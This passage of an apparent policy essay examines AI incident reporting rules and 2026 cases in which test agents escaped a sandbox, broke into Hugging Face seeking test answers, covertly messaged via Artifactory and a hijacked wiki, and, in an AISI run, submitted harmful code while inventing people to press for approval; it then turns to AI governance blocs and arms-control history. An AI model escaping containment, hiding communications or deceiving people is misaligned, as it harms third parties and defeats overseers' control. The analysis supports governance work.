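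Countries agreed on these duties in 2005, after China had concealed the spread of SARS, another coronavirus, for months. China did somewhat better with COVID-19, but not well. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority, not from a formal notification. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, after the deadline. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or soon afterwards, but nobody published the sequence until 11 January, when a Shanghai team did so without waiting for official approval. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

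As at Chernobyl, officials withheld information from their own people first. Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about Covid-19, and local officials had reason to fear the reaction of their superiors in Beijing. Nationalism had a clearer effect later. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins in April 2020, China responded by restricting imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. Such retaliation would discourage governments from investigating the next outbreak, but it can't explain why information was withheld for weeks in January.

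Nationalist objections have since affected the International Health Regulations themselves. In July 2025 the Trump administration rejected a set of amendments, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty, and six months later the United States left the WHO.

### The AI reporting rules

Three sets of reporting rules apply to developers of frontier models. Only the European and Californian ones require anyone to report an incident.

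| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Nothing; organisations volunteer accounts of their practices | None for incidents | The public, through the OECD | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
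| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", usually one that has caused harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |

The Hiroshima framework lets readers compare how companies say they would handle an incident. The simpler May 2026 version may attract more companies, but it is still voluntary and does not provide urgent warnings.

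The EU's deadlines come from a voluntary code that helps companies show they are obeying the AI Act. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, whose providers will report to national authorities instead.

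California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), companies must report any harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. They must also report stolen or altered model weights, and loss of control over a model, if these cause death or injury. The only incident they must report even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving its own developer, and the conditions for this are hard to meet.

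Under the health regulations, a doctor can report an unusual disease because it might cross a border, whereas California's SB 53 usually lets a company wait to report an incident until somebody is hurt, when the public may already know about it.

None of the three requires the recipient to warn another country. SB 53 reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the state publishes only a yearly anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The EU has more scope to share, because the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if they first sign confidentiality agreements, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes. Arnold and Llerena think the United States would gain from such an agreement, because the AI Office will receive reports that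 no American law requires.

### Who learned about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment, but they reached the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

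| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents using Artifactory to pass messages; the on-call team decides not to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, shuts it down and tells JFrog about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it, and says it has told law enforcement |
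| 20 July | OpenAI realises its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirms that the agents also hacked one of its customers |

On 31 July a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, OpenAI must have contacted the Commission within about a day of making the connection. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the intrusion dated 21 July, the day of the public announcement.

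California's law did not require a report. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only reporting trigger that could apply was the one for deception. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but say it would be hard to show that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk, as the law also requires. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, which this one was not. California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

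European law is less clear. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. This would cover the internal research model that did most of the damage, but it is a weaker defence for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. According to OpenAI, an agent running on Sol also executed code on one of Hugging Face's production servers, although it used a version of Sol with fewer safeguards than the one on sale. The AI Act's reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

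If the code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI's early contact with Brussels met it, assuming an informal briefing counts as a report. The more serious delay came earlier, when OpenAI concedes it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also says that the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July. As in Wuhan and at Chernobyl, important information was slow to reach the people who could have warned others. At OpenAI, this seems to have been because staff underestimated the problem, not because they feared their superiors.

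Nationalism doesn't explain this delay. An American company told a European regulator before it told the American public, and the main American law on the subject did not require it to report anything.

### A hijacked wiki and a British mistake

OpenAI took much longer to disclose another incident. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, making about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, but a spokesperson would not say when it had arrived.

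OpenAI had less reason to disclose the wiki incident than the Hugging Face one. Hugging Face had noticed the intruders, reported a crime and published an account before OpenAI knew it was involved, so somebody was likely to identify the agents eventually. The wiki was abandoned and nobody was watching it, which fits the earlier example, in which staying silent is advantageous when discovery is unlikely. The rules also gave OpenAI less guidance about the wiki. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases and promised a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

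Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published details of an accident in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

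In the worst of these cases, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had reasons to say nothing. The incident exposed weak monitoring at an organisation whose job is to test other people's models safely, and the institute relies on early access from the two companies whose models had misbehaved. It still told those affected, including GitHub, the platform the agents had used, and published what had gone wrong. GitHub and its users could have found an agent's public messages anyway, so the institute probably had little chance of keeping the whole affair secret.

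The institute's public account also helps other evaluators. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to restrict access and monitor tests as they run. Any institute that tests hacking skills can make the same changes without seeing Mythos's weights or the secret parts of the test, so publishing this kind of report gives away little that a rival could use.

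### The EU investigations

In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had already disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

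In its October requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The question was reasonable, but surprisingly basic given that the Hugging Face intrusion had happened about three months earlier. This suggests that telling a foreign government about an incident early does not guarantee that it learns what it most needs to know.

The outcome of the investigations may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, European law will not require companies to report accidents with models they have not yet released. These are often their most capable models, and the ones other governments know least about.

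Both companies are American, and the Trump administration has told its own AI institute to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The administration could treat a large fine as an attack on American industry, even though the Commission's questions would be just as relevant to a European developer. Fines could also make companies less willing to brief the Commission early. The Commission has tried to reduce that worry by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this principle will hold in practice.

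## Refusing common rules and forming rival groupings

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI as well as to European fines. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to bring AI under central control.

Opponents of common rules usually rely on one or more of three independent claims: that only a country's own elected government has the right to bind its citizens, that restraint lets a rival take the lead, and that rivals or protectionists can take over any international body strong enough to matter.

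### Who has the right to make the rules

The legal scholar Jeremy Rabkin argued in *Law without Nations?* (2005) that constitutional government requires sovereign states. Voters can't remove a treaty body that makes a bad rule, as they could a legislature, and changing a treaty takes the consent of other countries. This worry is more serious for AI than for most subjects because AI progresses quickly, and a rule that made sense when governments signed it may become useless or harmful before they can amend it.

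However, a treaty binds only governments that agree to it, and an elected government that ratifies one is using its sovereignty. Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik go further in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), arguing that international commitments can strengthen democracy at home, for example by making it harder for a well-organised interest group to get its way when that harms everyone else. That could matter for AI, where a few rich companies hold most of the information.

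Refusing common rules also exposes people to decisions they never voted on. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that one country's rules can't contain risks that cross borders, and proposes a framework centred on the UN. It was written for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and many contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, so its preference for the UN is unsurprising. The point about borders is still a good one, because any non-Americans among the people whose wiki OpenAI's agents took over had no say in American AI law.

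Governments also mean different things by sovereignty. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump jointly declared that state consent was of "paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. Xinhua's full text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. State consent differs from the democratic principle that Rabkin defends because it protects a ruler who faces no competitive election as well as it protects American voters.

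### Whether restraint hands the lead to a rival

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, describes a race to make the best AI, get other countries to use it, and secure the supply chains behind it. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he called this "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century".

The argument that countries are in an AI race suits nationalists, but many other people make it too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations". OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" while asking for relief from state laws. Joe Biden, who wanted safeguards, also insisted that America, not China, must lead. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core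 AI technologies.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the most ambitious version of the case for refusing common rules, which it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine's supporters expect AI to take over AI research. Progress would then speed up and the leader would pull away, until it could disable every rival's defences with little loss to itself. If they are right, losing by a few months could mean losing for good, and almost no safety measure that takes time would be worth the delay.

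The doctrine depends on progress accelerating, because steady exponential growth isn't enough to make a short lead decisive. Suppose two countries' AI systems improve at the same pace, with one country six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of two, but if it doubles every month, the lead is a factor of 64.

Amadori and colleagues note that supporters of the doctrine also assume people could control a superintelligent system, one far better than humans at nearly everything. Others expect equally fast progress but think humans would lose control, in which case winning the race would not help the winner.

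Abiri accepts national security as the goal but denies that deregulation serves it. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead gained by skipping safeguards won't last. But these scores don't measure how far behind China is in time, and even a short lead could matter if progress accelerated. China's own rules are better evidence for Abiri's view. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but it kept mandatory security assessments and algorithm registration. Chinese developers narrowed the gap under these requirements, though many of the requirements concern political content more than safety.

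Even if a government would lose its lead to a rival by restraining its own AI development, that is only a reason not to act alone, because a common rule would bind the rival too. A government that rejects such a rule has to believe that the rival would cheat without getting caught, or that winning is worth more than safety for both countries.

Abiri's title refers to a world in which every country drops its safeguards to get ahead and all of them end up less safe. Suppose a country that drops its safeguards alone gains 3 and its rival loses 3, and both also lose *c* from the added risk of a disaster. If both drop their safeguards, the gains cancel out and each loses 2*c*. If *c* is below 3, each still does better by dropping its safeguards, whatever the other does. If *c* is above 3, a country should keep its safeguards even when its rival doesn't, and no agreement is necessary. Abiri in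 effect believes that *c* is large, and concludes that a country can win only by staying out of the race.

Nationalism makes the bad outcome much more likely in this example. A government that subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own (a *k* of 0.5 in the earlier games) drops its safeguards whenever *c* is below 9, because it sees the rival's losses in a disaster as partly making up for its own. Two such governments could each take a risk that lowers their own payoff by almost 18, with no gain in return. A government with no nationalist feeling would also drop its safeguards if it thought *c* was close to zero. Much of the disagreement over common rules is about how likely a disaster is.

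### Whether rivals can capture international bodies

In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China's UN ambassador made a similar complaint about the United States in 2023, as Abiri recounts, accusing "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology.

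A country that keeps losing votes has more reason to worry about capture. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Losing a vote does not prove capture, though. The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, and Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because that would politicise the evidence. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's first report did not establish its independence.

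Governments can make it difficult for a rival to capture a standards body by insisting on decisions by consensus. This gives every member a veto, which any member can also use to block a rule for its own reasons. Staying away protects governments less, since the rival then faces fewer opponents.

### From Paris to Shenzhen

About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and warned European allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes.

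The United States refused to sign the statement, citing fears of too much regulation. Britain's Labour government also refused, but it said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the British government denied.

A year later, according to Time magazine, the United States declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Bengio. It had backed the first edition, which was prepared under Biden and came out nine days after Trump returned to office. About thirty countries and international bodies backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the EU. Fear of losing sovereignty or the AI race doesn't explain the American decision well, because the report is not binding and recommends no policies. The populist distrust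 of international expert bodies is a better explanation, though the administration may just have seen nothing to gain.

Later in February 2026 the United States did sign the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, along with China, Britain and more than eighty other countries. Kratsios told the same summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were consistent because the declaration contained only voluntary initiatives. But the Paris statement had been nonbinding too, so the United States probably refused to sign it more because of its wording and timing, three weeks into a new presidency, than because of any duty it created.

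In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN process led by governments might therefore have spent most of its effort on access to AI even without American resistance. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

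On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump told a meeting of leaders from APEC, a group of Pacific economies, that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he also said that superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on preventing AI security risks. Trump's objection to global rules left room for a bilateral deal, the form of agreement Pevehouse expects populists to prefer.

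### European rules as trade barriers

On 21 February 2025, weeks after taking office, Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology companies. The administration singled out the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant platforms treat competitors, and its Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content.

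In a joint trade statement that August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but did not agree on whether those laws were examples. Days later Trump threatened countries that kept such rules with tariffs and limits on chip exports. In December the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The same month, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

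American officials have a reasonable complaint about European rules. The largest technology companies are American, so European fines fall mostly on them. Companies often build one product for every market, which lets European legislators influence what Americans can buy. A government can also disguise protectionism as a safety measure, as Japan did with its standard for skis.

A rule can affect foreign companies more than domestic ones without discriminating against them. The AI Act's duties for developers apply to Mistral of France as well as to OpenAI. The elected European Parliament and ministers from the member states passed the Act, so the argument from sovereignty also supports Europe's right to decide what companies may sell there. The fairest test of discrimination would be whether the Commission treats a European company more leniently for the same conduct. Its expected investigations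 of OpenAI and Anthropic may not allow that comparison, because no European developer is known to have had a similar accident.

European lobbying probably did more than American pressure to bring about the EU's decision to delay parts of the AI Act. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The delay also spared European firms more than American ones. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which many European businesses use, but kept to its timetable for the duties on frontier developers, most of which are American. American threats may still have strengthened the European companies' case.

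### Pax Silica

The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group, in June 2026 despite the dispute over digital rules. The State Department had launched the group in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. LatestLY reported that the State Department insisted the group was "not about isolating others".

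Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology. They call trustworthy systems essential but accept no duty to test models or report incidents. The original version included a paragraph mentioning Trump's wish for an American-led "new era" in economic diplomacy, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. A copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits that paragraph, which suggests Washington will drop some nationalist language when partners would rather not sign it.

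India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Helberg used the occasion to reject "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. The group had 24 members by the end of its second summit, in Washington in June. The United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI. Helberg summed it up as the idea that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

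Pax Silica's members had promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, but when the summit opened, American export controls still kept foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Helberg said the government was managing the release of advanced models carefully to protect friends and partners from attacks. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance about future access. For them, Pax Silica is partly a safeguard against American nationalism, but it did not secure their access to these models in June.

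In a further step, Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November, which some press reports described as a nine-government pact to protect AI technology from China. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying the Financial Times, listed the signatories as the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds Singapore, and the Indian news agency PTI also counted ten signatories, in Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

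The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and set up five working groups, but took on no treaty obligations. They aim to improve security by preventing the illicit transfer of sensitive software, materials and know-how. This has some value for safety, because anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, but it doesn't help determine whether the model is dangerous while its owner controls it.

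China's state-run Science and Technology Daily called the group "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The Chinese ambassador had described American policy in similar terms three years earlier.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed China's alternative in July 2025. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

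Other countries signed soon afterwards, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

Unlike Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization is based on a treaty and will have a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) says the organization's purpose is to promote international cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Beijing says its practical work will focus on helping developing countries build their own capacity, which is closer to what governments asked for in the UN consultations than any testing programme would be.

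Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were dismissive, seeing more optics than clear commitments. They also said there were no Western members and few African ones. The remark about Africa is hard to reconcile with ten African signatories, but the doubt about commitments is fair, because a treaty can create a headquarters and a secretariat without obliging anyone to act on dangerous models.

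### Middle powers

Countries without a leading AI industry have reason to dislike having to choose between these groups. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are giant cloud-computing companies.

The most developed safety effort of this kind is the Network's joint testing, which eight governments and the European Commission have carried on without visible American participation. Regional bodies have done more on general principles. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the OECD, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, a group of South-East Asian states. These bodies pursue similar goals, including accountability, data protection and security cooperation, by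 different means. To make AI decisions transparent, for instance, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov argues that countries should accept each other's methods when those methods protect people equally well, instead of demanding identical rules.

That would avoid many disputes over sovereignty, and Turbov expects such agreement to survive changes of government because nobody negotiated it. It works less well for frontier models, because two countries can both require that AI decisions be explained and still not know whether a model can attack a power grid. Governments also lose little by endorsing a goal, so they may do less than their documents suggest.

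| | Members | Legal form | Main purpose | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 in June 2026, including the US, Britain, India, Japan and the EU | Nonbinding declaration | Secure supply chains | Support for "trustworthy systems" |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten Pax Silica members | Nonbinding declaration | Protect technology and infrastructure | Security against theft and interference |
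| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Treaty | Cooperation and capacity-building | "Safe" AI as a general aim |
| Joint testers in the Network | Eight governments and the European Commission | No treaty | Comparable tests | Tests of models and agents |

### Steps towards wider agreement or substitutes for it

Economists have a similar debate about regional trade deals. In 1991, Jagdish Bhagwati framed the question as whether these deals are building blocks or stumbling blocks for world trade. Export-control groups are a closer precedent for Pax Silica, and their history offers evidence for both sides.

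In 1949 the United States and its allies created a committee, CoCom, to coordinate limits on sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom existed to keep one side ahead of the other, so it could hardly have grown into an agreement between them. It never admitted the Soviet Union and closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start, but only because the Cold War had ended. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, began in the mid-1970s with seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and now has 48. The two rivals could work together because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

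Pax Silica looks more like CoCom. It can keep adding members, but its purpose rules out China, the member that a limit on frontier AI would need most. China says that any country may join the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it risks little by saying so while the United States is unlikely to apply. Tanner and colleagues report a worry that the two groups will encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Countries can still belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan does.

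A small group is more useful for developing tests than for setting limits, because outsiders can adopt a good test method without joining the group, whereas a limit works only if the main rivals accept it. The danger is that each bloc develops its own methods and then finds them hard to change.

Seven of the Network's ten members also belong to Pax Silica: Australia, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American government wants the other six to help protect its supply chains, and they want early access to American models for their testers. The six could offer their help in exchange for that access. A government that cares mainly about national advantage might accept such a bargain more readily than an appeal to common rules.

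## Agreements made by nationalist leaders

Nationalist leaders can sometimes make deals with rivals that moderates can't, because their supporters trust them not to give too much away. Nationalism could therefore help as well as hinder cooperation on AI safety. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both nationalists, agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents.

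### Why supporters trust a hawk

Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism, then visited Mao Zedong in Beijing in 1972. Americans still say that "only Nixon could go to China". Political scientists use the term "hawk's advantage" for the idea that a hawk, who distrusts rivals and favours military strength, can make peace with them more easily than a dove, who prefers conciliation.

The argument depends on what voters can learn from a leader's decision to sign a deal. Suppose they think half of all possible deals with a rival are good for their country. Suppose also that a hawk would sign 60% of the good deals and 10% of the bad ones, while a dove would sign 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Voters can then be 86% confident that a deal is good if a hawk signs it (0.6 / [0.6 + 0.1]), but only 60% confident if a dove does (0.9 / [0.9 + 0.6]).

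The hawk in this example also turns down four good deals in ing ten, while the dove turns down only one. If voters accept any deal that is more likely to be good than bad, the dove will secure more good agreements. The hawk does better only when voters or legislators are harder to convince. If they must be 75% confident that a deal is good, for instance, the dove can't get anything approved.

Supporters also have to believe that a hawkish leader is selective about which deals to sign. If they think the leader enjoys summits and would sign half of the bad deals too, the signature raises their confidence that the deal is good only from 50% to 55%.

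Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the hawk's advantage in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a series of survey experiments. They varied whether an American president had a hawkish or dovish reputation and whether the president tried to make peace with a rival. Hawks who tried fared better with the public than doves who did, even when the attempt failed. People had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk, as the argument predicts. They were also more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, so the hawk gained personally from the overture.

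In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz use a survey experiment and historical evidence to study what presidents have to concede to win support for arms control. They argue that doves can also win approval, but usually have to give hawkish senators more in return, such as new weapons programmes. A dove may therefore secure a treaty but end up with a larger arsenal than planned.

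Hawks and nationalists are not the same, however. A hawk may value alliances and international organisations, and a nationalist may want to stay out of foreign wars. These experiments are about hawks, so they apply to Trump only as far as Americans consider him tough on China.

### Nixon, Carter, Reagan and Obama

American nuclear treaties with Moscow fit the argument fairly well.

| Treaty | President | Senate vote |
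|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88 to 2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Jimmy Carter, Democrat | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ronald Reagan, Republican | 93 to 5 |
| New START, 2010 | Barack Obama, Democrat | 71 to 26 |

Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers at about 2,350 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The United States had more bombers and warheads, but a dovish president would have found those launcher numbers very hard to defend.

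Even Nixon had to make concessions to win support for the agreements. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that he would back them only if it funded new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, also got Congress to demand that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers of weapons.

Carter conceded more to critics of arms control but won less support for his treaty. He approved a large new missile, the MX, in the same month he signed SALT II, but critics still said the treaty favoured Moscow. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he asked the Senate to postpone its vote. The invasion would have hurt any president's treaty, so this case doesn't clearly show how much Carter's reputation mattered. The Senate never approved SALT II. Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but as president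 he kept to its main limits until 1986.

Reagan's INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. Some conservative activists accused Reagan of appeasement, but only four Republican senators voted against the treaty.

Obama needed Republican votes for New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. To win them, he promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities and programmes. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty, which was enough to pass it but far fewer than had supported Reagan's treaty.

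Party affiliation explains these votes about as well as reputation does. Democratic senators tended to support arms control whoever proposed it, while Republicans were much more willing to support it under a Republican president. A moderate Republican president might therefore have won as much support as a hawkish one. The treaties also differed in content, and four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

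The INF Treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who was not a hawk and wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. He accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Reagan's reputation helped him win support for the treaty at home, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union agreed to terms so favourable to the United States.

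### How the treaties ended

The five presidents after Nixon kept the ABM Treaty, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. In 2014 Obama's administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and Trump withdrew in August 2019. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the two governments were arguing over intelligence that neither would fully publish. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

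Trump and Vladimir Putin were both nationalists, but the American case against the treaty began under Obama, and NATO allies accepted that case. Nationalism probably made the treaty less likely to be repaired, though it did not create the Russian missile or the Chinese ones.

New START is an example of a nationalist leader passing up an easy agreement. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Accepting would not have required a Senate vote, and few Republicans would have called Trump weak for doing so. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had reached no such agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A hawkish reputation makes it easier for a leader to sell a deal at home, but the leader still has to want the deal enough to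 make it.

### The American and Chinese talks on AI

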